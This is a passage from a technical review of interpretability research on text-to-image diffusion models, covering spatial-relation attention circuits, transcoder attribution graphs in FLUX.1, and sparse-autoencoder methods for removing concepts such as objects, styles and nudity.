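They conclude that packing the relation and the object into one word makes the mechanism brittle, but their CLIP model is a counterexample. It also reads the relation mainly from the second shape word, and removing its two relation heads lowers relation accuracy towards chance, yet adding "the" to the caption does not harm it. The brittleness must therefore also depend on how T5's vectors react to small changes in wording. Training the T5 model on captions with and without "the" would show whether it can learn to ignore the difference.

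### What a head reads and what it writes

*A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2026) examined a smaller T5 model with six layers and 36 cross-attention heads. Setting the output of one head, L0H0, to zero reduced spatial accuracy from 0.84 to 0.35. Removing L1H2 as well increased the drop to 64 percentage points.

The joint loss is 8.6 points more than the sum of the separate losses (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 15.7), which implies that removing L1H2 alone causes a loss of only about 7 points. The two heads therefore seem to partly back each other up. None of the other heads that Li and Wang tested showed an interaction of more than 1.3 points.

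Li and Wang also analysed the weights of the two heads in two parts. The query and key matrices, or QK circuit, determine how much each image position takes from each word. The value and output matrices, or OV circuit, determine what the head writes there. As an invented example, if the QK circuit gives "upper left" an attention weight of 0.6 in the top left corner and 0.1 in the bottom right, and the OV circuit turns the phrase into a vector w, the top left corner receives 0.6w and the bottom right 0.1w. Later layers can then use the amount of w to determine how far to the upper left a position lies. An attention map would show only the two attention weights. Li and Wang found that the QK circuits produce directional patterns and that the OV circuits carry these patterns into the residual stream.

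The part of the circuit that sets objects' colours and shapes is spread across layer 2. Removing it alone has almost no effect, but removing it together with layer 0 damages colour and shape far more than expected from their separate effects. An experimenter who measured only spatial accuracy would have missed this. The relation circuit formed quickly, between epochs 750 and 1,000 of training (an epoch is one pass through the data), and accuracy rose about 200 epochs later.

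Li and Wang describe the heads as converting each relation token into a pattern, but Wang and colleagues found that a T5 model hardly needs the relation words. The ablation can't show which words a head relies on, because zeroing the head removes what it reads from every word. The weights show what a head would do with a relation token, but the head may rely mostly on other words. Hiding the relation words from L0H0 alone, and then the shape words, would show which of them it uses.

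### An ablation study without the right comparison

The ablations by Wang and colleagues are convincing because they changed the arrangement of the shapes and because removing other heads did not. Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, makes broader causal claims on weaker evidence. Roy studied U-Nets with eight attention heads, using 2,000 synthetic faces and 2,000 photographs of real ones. The experiments removed groups of layers and measured the increase in the error of the noise prediction:

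impact = (error after ablation − normal error) / normal error

On synthetic faces at one noise level, the normal error was 0.0246. Removing the early encoder layers raised it to 0.0304, an impact of 23.5%, and removing the middle layers raised it to 0.0624, an impact of 153.8%. (The abstract gives a different range, 25.6% to 128.3%.)

These figures show that the network needs its middle layers to predict noise well, but not what those layers do, because almost any damage to the network increases this error. Removing a whole group of layers can also produce off-distribution activations, and Roy reports no comparison with removing random parts of the same size or replacing the missing activations with their averages. The statistical tests address only whether the differences could be due to chance.

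Roy also names individual heads after functions such as edge detection, texture analysis and semantic integration, based mainly on entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention. But the "edge" head has an entropy of 3.18 ± 0.12 and the "texture" head 3.09 ± 0.18, so entropy does not distinguish them. Their importance scores, which Roy bases on interventions, are only 0.0011 and 0.00027. To support the labels, Roy would have to show, for example, that removing the "edge" head damages edges more than it damages textures, and more than removing another head does.

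Roy also concludes that real faces need more complex circuits than synthetic ones. Measured complexity was 8.4% higher for real faces at the lowest noise level tested, but 2.1% lower at the highest. The averages across noise levels differed only slightly, at 0.116 for real faces and 0.114 for synthetic ones.

### Do large models work this way?

Wang and colleagues tried their tools on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model that also uses T5. It placed objects so unreliably that only 8 of 30 object pairs were usable. They hid one word at a time in the most accurate prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", and found that the spatial information was mostly in the relation word, with some in the nouns. They regard this as consistent with their small models, but it is nearly the reverse of what the small T5 model did. They also used the weight calculation to pick out three candidate heads, but did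 not test them with ablations.

*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against the merged-word mechanism. Before each word's vector reached Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1[schnell] or FLUX.2 Klein, the researchers replaced it with the average of that word's vectors from unrelated sentences where it stood at the same position. This removed the context, so the vector for "square" could no longer contain "upper left". A vision-language model judged the resulting pictures to be about as good as the normal ones, even for prompts with spatial relations. When the averages also ignored a word's position, the pictures for complex prompts got worse, just as the small random-embedding model failed without position codes.

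Large models can therefore work out a relation from separate words and their order, which makes them look more like the random-embedding model. However, the experiment shows only that they can do without the merged information, and they may still use it when it is available. These models also use joint attention, so "square" could pick up "upper left" from its neighbours inside the denoising network, which could not happen in the PixArt-style models. Finally, matching the normal pictures is easier on prompts where those pictures are often wrong.

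This weakens Wang and colleagues' suggestion that better text encoders may matter more than better diffusion transformers. Text encoders do lose spatial information. According to *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), CLIP's text encoder keeps 98% of the colour signal in the words but only 52% of the signal about spatial relations, and a wider encoder is no better. But when Wang and colleagues' small CLIP model drew the right shapes, it arranged them correctly in over 98% of pictures, so enough spatial information can survive for a simple task.

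A different kind of experiment supports their more general claim that the way a condition is encoded affects which mechanism a network learns. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained small U-Nets on computer-drawn scenes of one to three objects, with the objects' locations as input. A model that received the locations as a grid could later place up to seven objects, while one that received them as a list could place only three. When Bradley changed the architecture so that each part of the picture depended only on nearby pixels and nearby locations, the list version could place up to nine. In SDXL, each pixel also depends mainly on its surroundings, but most parts of the prompt affect the whole picture. Bradley found signs that parts of the prompt act more selectively only in the network's internal features.

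The small models also leave out a harder meaning of "left", because their training prompts always use the word for the left side of the picture. If a person faces the viewer, an object to that person's left belongs on the right of the picture. A fixed slope across the canvas would put it on the wrong side, so the network would have to account for the person's orientation. In Gu and colleagues' simplest test, average accuracy across the 22 models was 35.3% when the prompt described the layout as the viewer sees it, and 21.5% when it described the same layout from an object's point of view.

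## Can a feature be traced back through the network to its sources?

Wang and colleagues could connect the words "upper left" to a layout because their models had few enough attention heads to test one by one. Testing every component is impractical in a large generator. The dictionaries that Mazur and colleagues trained on FLUX.1[schnell] contain about 1.6 million features, and any of them might influence a later one. Mazur and colleagues therefore start from one feature, such as one that responds to red areas, and calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to its activation. They then do the same for the strongest contributors. This produces an attribution graph, which shows which features activated which others for one prompt at one denoising step. Researchers can then use interventions to test the links that look important.

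### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

SAEs cannot easily supply these links. One SAE can describe what goes into an MLP and another what comes out, but the MLP has thousands of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a mixture of features. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the strengths of two features. Raising a from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0 if b is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 if b is 1. The strength of the link from a to the output therefore depends on b.

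A researcher can still measure the link between two features on one input, but the result may not hold for others. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a language model in which patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The researcher can't tell from that experiment whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish ones always do.

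Their solution is to replace the MLP with a transcoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

output = W_dec · z + b_dec

This looks like an SAE, but x is the MLP's input, and training compares the output with what the MLP produces from that input. A penalty on the entries of z keeps most features inactive. Each feature has an encoder direction f_enc, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction f_dec, which it adds to the residual stream. In the simplest case, where nothing but the residual stream connects two features, the earlier one contributes

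z · (f_dec · f_enc)

to the later one's value before the ReLU. Only z depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 3 always contributes 1.5.

### Transcoders for FLUX.1

Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for the image stream and one for the text stream in each of the first 16 two-stream blocks of FLUX.1[schnell]. Each has 49,152 features and learned from about 256 million recorded inputs and outputs, collected over all four denoising steps. Like TIDE, the transcoders rescale and shift their input according to the timestep. This made almost no difference in the image stream. In the text stream, leaving it out doubled the error at block 6, and at block 12 the transcoder needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features for a similar error. (Block numbers start at 0.)

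The transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs about as well as SAEs with the same number of active features, or slightly better. When all 32 transcoders replaced the MLPs at once, the final latent images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The new pictures kept the composition and style but differed in textures and small objects.

The features become more abstract with depth. In the image stream, block 6 has features for vertical edges, red areas and the boundaries between colours. Block 12 has features for cat eyes, hands gripping objects, reflections and cast shadows. Block 18, which has separate transcoders, has a feature for the surface that supports a scene. In the text stream, earlier blocks have features for phrases such as "crochet teddy bear", while later blocks have features that respond mostly to the token marking the end of the prompt. This fits other evidence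 that text tokens lose their original content as they pass through the network. These examples come from the 256 highest-scoring features in each transcoder, so the rest may be harder to interpret.

In language models, plain neurons may do nearly as well as transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built attribution graphs directly from MLP neurons and measured how much of each graph avoided error terms. With 10 to 100 units active, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons, but another type of transcoder did not. The same comparison in FLUX.1 would show whether training 32 dictionaries is worthwhile.

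### Building the graph

The method adapts one developed for language models in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The main idea is to hold every nonlinear operation between features fixed, so that the features' contributions add up.

1. Run the generator on a prompt. At one denoising step, save the attention weights, the factors by which the normalisation layers rescale their inputs, and the inputs and outputs of the MLPs.
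2. Build a copy of the first 16 blocks that uses the saved attention weights and factors, with a transcoder in place of each MLP. Add each transcoder's error on this prompt as a constant, so that the copy gives the same output as the original.
3. Choose a target feature and run one backward pass from it. This gives the direct contribution of every earlier feature, error term and input.
4. Run a backward pass from each of the 50 features that seem to influence the target most. Continue in batches of 50 until 1,000 features have had their own pass, and combine the remaining features into error terms.
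5. Add up each feature's contributions over all positions, so that a feature active on 200 patches appears once instead of 200 times.
6. Separately for the text and image streams, keep the fewest sources that account for 80% of the stream's influence on the target, then the fewest links that account for 98% of the influence passing through links. Keep all error terms.

In step 3, the contribution of a source feature to the target is

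A = z · (g ⊙ gate)ᵀ f_dec

where z is the source's activation and f_dec is the direction it writes. The gate is a list of multipliers that FLUX.1 applies to an MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The gradient g measures how much the target's value before the ReLU would change with each number in the residual stream just after the source's block. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. In words, the contribution is how active the source is, times how strongly the direction it writes pushes the target up or down.

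Suppose, for example, that f_dec = (0.6, 0.8), gate = (0.5, 1) and g = (4, 1). Then g ⊙ gate = (2, 1), and its dot product with f_dec is 2. If the source has an activation of 3, it contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the target.

The gradient already includes every route through the frozen attention layers, so the same formula covers links from text to image and from image to text. Before any small links are dropped, the contributions satisfy

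h − b = ΣA

where h is the target's value before the ReLU and b collects the constants.

To measure influence across several links in steps 4 and 6, the method divides each contribution by the total size of all contributions to the same feature. If one feature supplies half the input to a second, and the second supplies 40% of the input to the target, that path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A feature's influence on the target is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the target.

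For targets in the image stream, adding up positions reduced the median graph from 10,356 nodes to 900, and pruning reduced it to 310. The pruned graph still had 16,297 links, far too many to read in full. Building and checking one graph typically took 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

### What a graph leaves unexplained

The error terms are large. Mazur and colleagues calculated what makes up h − b in 86 graphs.

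| Source | Targets in the text stream | Targets in the image stream |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Error terms | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Inputs to the first block | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Links too small to record | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Lost in pruning | 5.8% | 4.4% |

For a feature such as "red area", the graph therefore attributes less than half of the activation to interpretable sources.

It also doesn't show why the model attends where it does. With the prompt "a red cube on a wooden table", a graph could show information about "red" reaching the cube's patches, but not why those patches attended to "red" more than to "wooden". This may be the most important part of explaining how the model matches colours to objects. The language-model versions have the same gap. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the direct effects in its graphs as exact but notes that they omit the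 features' effects on attention patterns.

Finally, a graph ends at its target feature, not at the image. After the 16 blocks that the graphs cover, FLUX.1 has three more two-stream blocks and 38 single-stream blocks. Only an intervention can show whether the target feature affects the image.

### Do the links exist in the original model?

The copy used for tracing matches the original model because it includes the saved errors, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. Mazur and colleagues therefore tested the graphs on the unmodified FLUX.1[schnell]. In each graph, they ablated the 30 most influential features one at a time and measured how much the other 29 changed. They then compared these changes with the influence the graph predicted.

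The median rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.69 for graphs with image targets and 0.56 for text targets. Ameisen and colleagues reported a mean of 0.72 for a similar test in a language model. The graphs are a useful but imperfect guide to which features matter. The comparison ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether a source activates or suppresses its target.

The 86 graphs also come from case studies that Mazur and colleagues found by inspecting about 2,000 features, not from a random sample. The cases that follow therefore show what a graph can reveal, but not how often it reveals something useful. To evaluate the interventions, annotators compared pictures with and without each one, not knowing which intervention they were judging. They labelled 4,099 pairs in ten experiments, five with three annotators and five with only one.

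### From the prompt to the picture in four steps

The graphs show attribution shifting rapidly from the text stream to the image stream. Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image-stream features at each of FLUX.1[schnell]'s four steps, and at matching noise levels in FLUX.1[dev] (50 steps) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (40 steps). The table gives the text stream's share of the attribution, ignoring signs.

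| Noise level (1 is pure noise) | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| about 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| about 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| about 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

The two FLUX models end with almost the same text share. FLUX.1[dev] starts with a lower share because of six features that were barely active at the first step, and without them its starting share would be 88.2%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text share falls much more slowly, and about half of all attribution at the first step comes directly from the encoded prompt rather than from text-stream features.

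Each graph covers only one step, so these figures do not measure the prompt's total effect on the finished picture. If the prompt causes a cat to form in the first step, that cat is part of the noisy image that enters the second step, and it is counted as an image source in the second step's graph. At the first step, the image contains no cat yet, so the cat has to come from the text.

An intervention confirmed that the text features matter early in generation. With 12 prompts about cats and three seeds each, suppressing the text-stream features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures. Suppressing them equally strongly during the last two steps never removed it. Suppressing the image-stream cat features late in generation would show whether those features maintain the cat at that stage or whether it is too late to remove it.

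### The white stop sign

FLUX.1[schnell] often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. To find out why, Mazur and colleagues traced a feature in block 10 that is active on red areas of any object. Across prompts, the main sources in its graph are text features for the word "red", for related colours such as orange, and for things that are usually red, such as tomatoes. For the white stop sign, features that respond to "stop sign" increase the red feature's activation, while those that respond to "white" decrease it.

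Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "stop sign" features contribute +9, all other sources +1, the "white" features −4, and the constants −2. The total is 4, which is above zero, so the red feature is active even though the prompt asked for white. Without the "stop sign" contribution, the total would be −5 and the red feature would be inactive.

Suppressing the red feature alone usually left the sign red, but suppressing it together with three of its sources in the graph usually produced the requested colour. The same method worked for a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate. This may be because the "stop sign" features also activate other features for red, which remain active when the experimenter suppresses only one.

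However, this compares changing four features with changing one, so the improvement could come from the larger intervention. Mazur and colleagues therefore compared methods that each suppressed the red feature and three others at the same strength, using eight prompts with 30 seeds each. They chose the other three features either from the graph or by simpler rules. The best simple rule picked text features that tended to be active together with the red feature in 48 other prompts.

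One annotator found the requested colour in 82.1% of the pictures when the companions came from the graph and in 76.7% when they were chosen by co-activation, a difference that could be due to chance. Without any intervention, the figure was 36.2%. The intervention destroyed the object in 13.8% of the pictures with the graph's companions and in 21.7% with those chosen by co-activation. The graph's main advantage in this model is therefore that it does less damage, but the co-activation rule comes close and takes less compute.

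A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judged the pictures from the other two models. The table gives its judgements for all three models, counting only the cases where it judged the object red without an intervention. Each cell shows the share of cases with the requested colour, then the share in which the object was destroyed.

| Three companions chosen by | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
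|---|---|---|---|
| None (red feature only) | 21.6% / 0% | 19.3% / 2.4% | 22.2% / 0% |
| Activation on the prompt | 52.3% / 0% | 19.3% / 42.2% | 36.4% / 1.0% |
| Contrast with neutral wording | 17.1% / 82.0% | 22.9% / 77.1% | 24.2% / 63.6% |
| Co-activation in other prompts | 72.1% / 18.0% | 62.7% / 31.3% | 41.4% / 57.6% |
| Attribution graph | 79.3% / 13.5% | 81.9% / 7.2% | 65.7% / 33.3% |

The evidence for the graph is strongest in FLUX.1[dev], where it beat co-activation by 19 percentage points and destroyed far fewer objects. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph did better than co-activation but still destroyed a third of the objects. In FLUX.1[schnell], the judge found less damage with the graph than with co-activation, but the difference was not significant.

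Every intervention used a single strength, which may suit some sets of features better than others. For instance, choosing companion features by their activation on the prompt destroyed no objects in FLUX.1[schnell], so a stronger intervention might have fixed more colours. Comparing success rates at an equal rate of destroyed objects would be fairer.

The same red feature illustrates how colours leak between objects. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of a blue feature includes weak contributions from text features for red. Across 16 such prompts, amplifying these text features turned the blue object red in 25% of pictures and the surroundings red in 62.5%. The features can therefore cause leakage, but amplifying them doesn't control it precisely.

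### A bat without baseball

A graph can also reveal features that a search for the concept's name would miss. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", Mazur and colleagues distinguished between a concept feature, which responds to the words "baseball bat", and context features, which contribute to it but respond to words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the concept feature tended to replace the bat with something related, such as a ball, while suppressing the context features tended to leave a plain wooden stick.

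Annotators judged pictures generated from 16 prompts with three seeds each. With the context features suppressed, they judged that the object had lost its identity but kept its shape in 87.5% of pictures, and had disappeared or become something else in 6.3%. With the concept feature suppressed, the figures were 27.1% and 45.8%. With both suppressed, a recognisable bat remained in 2.1% of pictures.

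The separation is striking, but its size depends on who judges the pictures. With the context features suppressed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B classified only 37.5% of pictures as showing a "plain stick", because it classified many of the sticks as clear bats. The annotators agreed with one another much more often than with the model, so their figure is probably more reliable, although the boundary between a stick and a bat is vague.

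Context features can also shift the meaning of an ambiguous word. The prompt "a bat" normally produces the animal. Amplifying five baseball features produced a baseball scene or object in 33% of pictures at one strength and 70% at a higher one.

### A feature that suppresses cats

Links can also be negative. In the graph of a cat feature, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that responds to "dog" and suppresses cat features. If it prevents cats from appearing in pictures of dogs, removing it might allow a cat to appear.

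Suppressing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 pictures. Suppressing only the features for "dog" produced a cat in 2.8%. Suppressing both produced a cat in 36.1%, even though each suppression was weaker than when applied alone. The joint intervention worked on every seed in the paper's example images, but much less often in this blind test.

The result still supports the negative link, which the earlier ablation test could not check. The mechanism looks like one of Heimersheim and Nanda's "and" gates, in which a cat would appear only if the dog features are weak and nothing is suppressing the cat features. A control that combined the dog features with an unrelated text feature would show whether this particular suppressor is needed, or whether any additional disturbance sometimes produces another common pet.

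### Left, right and reflections

The graphs also give some evidence of how a large model handles the relations that Wang and colleagues studied in small ones. In block 7 of FLUX.1[schnell], Mazur and colleagues found text features for "left" and "right". For the prompt "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph of a feature for red contains the "left" features. When the two objects swap places in the prompt, the graph contains the "right" features instead. Both sets of features respond to the words for the object as well as the location word, so some binding of object and place has already happened in the text stream.

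For 16 prompts with the red object on the left, weakening "left" while strengthening "right" moved the object to the right half in 85% of cases. Weakening "left" alone at the same strength moved it in 39%. The opposite change, which favors the existing layout, did not alter the composition in 97.5% of cases. This is a good control because random damage would not depend on the direction of the change. The method works only in a narrow range of strengths. At about a third of the strength used here, almost nothing happened, and at three times that strength, 59 of 80 pictures were degraded beyond recognition.

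The graphs do not show how these text features become a layout. Mazur and colleagues found no clearly interpretable spatial features in the image stream. In the small models, attention heads turned the relation into a slope across the canvas, and a graph that freezes attention cannot explain this kind of step.

Tracing also helped to find a feature for reducing reflections with less damage to the surface. A feature in block 12 responds to reflections in water and mirrors, but suppressing it often distorted the water as well. In its graph, a similar feature in block 11 had a contribution about ten times larger than any other. Suppressing the block 11 feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 pictures, and the surface stayed intact in 38 of them. For the block 12 feature, the surface stayed intact in 18 of 48 such pictures. Suppressing two other block 11 features with very small contributions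 changed none of 85 pictures. Here the graph correctly indicated which of several features to change, although this experiment had only one annotator, and the vision-language model counted far fewer weakened reflections.

### When the text features are right but the picture is wrong

Sometimes features in the text stream match the prompt but the picture does not. Given "a room without a cat", FLUX.1[schnell] usually draws a cat. Mazur and colleagues found text features for emptiness that respond to "without" and "empty". Amplifying these features produced a room with no cat in 12.5% of pictures, barely more than the 8.75% without an intervention. Suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures.

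They conclude that information about emptiness does not pass from the text stream to the image stream. Alternatively, the emptiness features may never have represented "no cat". A feature that responds to "without" and "abandoned" may represent a deserted room, which can still contain a cat.

There is a similar mismatch for numbers. When prompts asked for five objects, the model drew 5.31 on average. Amplifying the text features for different numbers changed the count as follows.

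| Number amplified | Average count |
|---|---|
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| None | 5.31 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Features for larger numbers produced more objects, but amplifying the feature for "five" moved the count further from five. The features therefore affect quantity without setting an exact number. In the graphs, the prompt "five apples" activates features for every number from two to eight and one for "several", which may explain why.

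The hardest case to correct was a bicycle with square wheels. The feature for "round" was already weak for this prompt, and suppressing it further had no effect. Amplifying image features for angular shapes added square outlines around the wheels, which stayed round.

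## Does suppressing a concept's features remove the concept?

Mazur and colleagues removed a cat from a picture of a room by suppressing the text features for "cat", but this was one animal in one kind of scene. A harder test is to remove a concept whenever a prompt asks for it, in any style, without changing anything else. If a few features cause horses to appear, suppressing them should remove the horse and leave the rest of the picture intact. Researchers usually attempt this for practical reasons, such as stopping a generator from producing nudity or copying an artist's style. Their methods also test, on a large scale, whether features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cause concepts to appear.

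### Turning features negative

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained SAEs on activations from all 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They chose which layers to use by ablating the U-Net's cross-attention blocks one at a time. Removing one block in the expanding half damaged objects most, and removing the next almost erased the style, so they trained one SAE on each of these two blocks. Each SAE has 20,480 features, with about 32 active at each image position.

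To find the features for bears, the method compares activations from prompts with and without bears. It scores each feature at each step by the difference in its share of the total activation, much as Surkov and colleagues did to move features between pictures. Most features score close to zero, and the method selects about two per object on average.

Wherever a selected feature is more active than usual, the method replaces its coefficient z with

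z′ = γ · μ · z

where μ is the feature's average coefficient on pictures of the concept and γ is a negative number. Suppose z = 4, μ = 0.5 and γ = −10. Then z′ = −20. Ordinary ablation would set the coefficient to 0, a change of 4, but this edit changes it by 24. For styles, one feature per step and γ = −1 were enough. For objects, Cywiński and Deja tuned γ separately and chose values from −1 to −30.

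A negative coefficient can cancel more than the feature contributes. Suppose an activation contains 10 units of "horse", and the selected feature supplies 3 of them. Setting the feature to zero leaves the 7 units that other features supply. To cancel those as well, the experimenter has to set the feature to −7. If a strongly negative γ removes the concept, this therefore shows that the feature's direction can counteract the concept, but not that the network needs this feature to draw it.

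Cywiński and Deja also added style features while the model generated from an empty prompt, and the pictures took on the corresponding styles. This is separate evidence that these features affect the image.

### One feature for each concept

Removal takes more trial and error when several features share a concept. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, therefore train the SAE to concentrate each concept in one feature. They start with an ordinary SAE and assign each of 70 concepts (20 objects and 50 styles) to the feature with the highest score for it. They then continue training, using the prompts as labels. When a prompt names concept c, the loss includes the term

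−log σ(v_c)

where v_c is the assigned feature's value before the SAE selects its most active features, and σ converts that value to a number between 0 and 1. The term is 0.69 when v_c = 0 and 0.02 when v_c = 4, so training pushes the feature up. Other terms encourage sparsity and discourage correlation between object features and style features.

For "flowers", the highest score rose from 0.017 to 0.040. Each concept has only one feature, so tuning its removal takes 7 trials instead of 210. The average γ for objects is −6.6, compared with −21.25 for SAeUron. The edit isn't necessarily gentler, because the formula multiplies γ by the feature's average activation, which the extra training raises.

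The training also doesn't guarantee a separate feature for each concept. The labelled loss term pushes the assigned feature's activation up when its concept is present, but only the general sparsity term pushes it down when other concepts are present. In the main version of SAEmnesia, cats and dogs still shared their most active feature at 10 of the denoising steps, the same number as in SAeUron.

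### Changing the encoded prompt instead

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, leave the denoising network alone and edit its text input. They trained an SAE on a late layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. To suppress a concept, they run a short description of it through the SAE's encoder and add the result to the user's encoded prompt with a negative strength λ:

x′ = x + W_dec(λ · z_concept)

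On a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, setting λ = −0.5 reduced the share of images in which a detector found nudity from 17.8% to 0.36%. The SAE had been trained on these same prompts, which may have helped. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score fell slightly, from 31.3 to 30.8.

In a user study with 50 images, 22 people preferred the steered image 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9% of the time. The originals were all safe, so this shows that steering does little harm when there is nothing to remove. Kim and Ghadiyaram found that stronger steering sometimes changed other details, such as the style of a bench.

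The method subtracts every feature that the description activates, so it doesn't test any of them individually. Like the closed-form edits of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, it also changes the denoising network's input rather than what the network can generate.

### Twenty objects in fifty styles

To compare removal methods, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, collected 20 photographs for each of 20 kinds of object, from bears to waterfalls, and converted every photograph into 60 artistic styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and trained two classifiers, one to recognise the object and one to recognise the style. The SAE studies use 50 of the styles, with prompts such as "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style". When the aim is to remove an object, the benchmark has three measures:

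- **Unlearning accuracy** is the share of pictures from prompts for the removed object in which the classifier does not recognise it.
- **In-domain retain accuracy** is the share of pictures from prompts for other objects in which the classifier recognises the right object.
- **Cross-domain retain accuracy** is the share of pictures from unrelated prompts in which the classifier recognises the right style.

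For style removal, objects and styles swap roles in these definitions. A method can do well on the first measure by damaging the whole model. For example, UCE removed 94.3% of objects, but the classifier then recognised only 39.4% of the objects it was meant to keep.

A more basic weakness of unlearning accuracy is that the classifier has to choose one of 20 objects, even if the picture contains none of them. A random guess would miss the removed object 95% of the time, so a picture of pure static would probably count as a success. Zhang and colleagues found that pictures from a method called ESD often had no identifiable object, and that the classifier mostly labelled them "sea" or "trees". Cywiński and Deja also report that the classifier's answers become largely random once SAeUron has removed an object. The other two measures use different prompts, so they don't measure the quality of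 the edited pictures.

By these measures, SAeUron removed 96.8% of styles, while the classifiers still recognised 98.7% of the other styles and 98.1% of the objects. Objects are harder to remove, and SAEmnesia improved on SAeUron for all three measures. Zhang and colleagues found that removed concepts can partly return when someone deliberately tries to recover them, so a high score does not prove that the model can no longer draw them.

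### More than half the pictures have artifacts

The benchmark scores don't measure damage to the edited pictures. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) examined this damage directly in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. Three of them had also worked on SAEmnesia, so they were partly criticising their own method. The team tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia, Surkov and colleagues' SAE for SDXL Turbo, and G-SAE, a supervised SAE that they adapted from language models.

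First, they recorded activations at the edited layer with and without the edit, using the median strength for each method. With the edit, 27.6% of the values fell outside the original distribution for SAeUron and 28.0% for SAEmnesia, so SAEmnesia's smaller multipliers didn't keep activations closer to normal. The lengths of the original activation vectors were concentrated around 100, but some edited vectors reached 1,000. About half of the edited lengths fell outside the original distribution (51.3% for SAeUron and 44.7% for SAEmnesia).

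They then used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to check for artifacts such as grey blobs, ghostly silhouettes and nearly blank pictures. It detected artifacts in 57.0% of SAeUron's pictures and 49.8% of SAEmnesia's, compared with 2% for the unaltered model. In examples with horses, strong suppression damaged the picture, while weak suppression did not completely remove the horse.

Such damage can make removal look more successful than it is. On prompts that tend to produce nudity, SAEmnesia reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 743 to 47, but 98% of the edited pictures had artifacts. A detector may miss a body in a ruined picture even if the edit had no specific effect on the concept of nudity.

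The off-distribution activations are a plausible cause of the artifacts, but the two rates aren't proportional across methods. For SDXL Turbo, 83.7% of the activation values were off-distribution and 61.0% of the images had artifacts. SAeUron had nearly as many artifacts with a third as many off-distribution values. The models and layers differ, so other causes may contribute, possibly including classifier-free guidance. SAeUron's edit grows with the feature's activation, so it can be larger in the prompted pass than in the unprompted one, and guidance magnifies the difference.

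### Replacing patches instead of steering

Cassano and colleagues' alternative, patch embedding replacement, uses the features only to locate the object. At each denoising step, it works as follows:

1. Mark every image position where at least one of the concept's features is more active than its average.
2. Extend the marked area by one position in each direction.
3. Replace the activation at each marked position with the activation from a random unmarked position in the same picture.

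For example, if an object covers 3 × 3 positions on a 16 × 16 grid, the method replaces up to 25 activations with copies from the other 231 positions. It doesn't need a strength γ. The table gives the results for removing objects.

| Method | Target removed | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised | Pictures with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron features, patches replaced | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 16.3% |
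| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia features, patches replaced | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.1% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 43.1% |
| G-SAE features, patches replaced | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 13.9% | 85.6% | not measured | 61.0% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE features, patches replaced | 14.4% | 86.1% | not measured | 8.0% |

Replacing patches greatly reduces artifacts for every method. Removal remains nearly as effective for SAeUron and SAEmnesia and becomes clearly more effective for G-SAE. The reduction in artifacts varies by object. With SAeUron's features, the artifact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans.

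Without step 2, SAeUron's removal fell from 85.4% to 49.1%, so information about an object extends beyond the positions where its features are clearly active. In SAEmnesia, copying from the nearest unmarked position instead of a random one also made removal less effective, perhaps because nearby activations still contain some information about the object.

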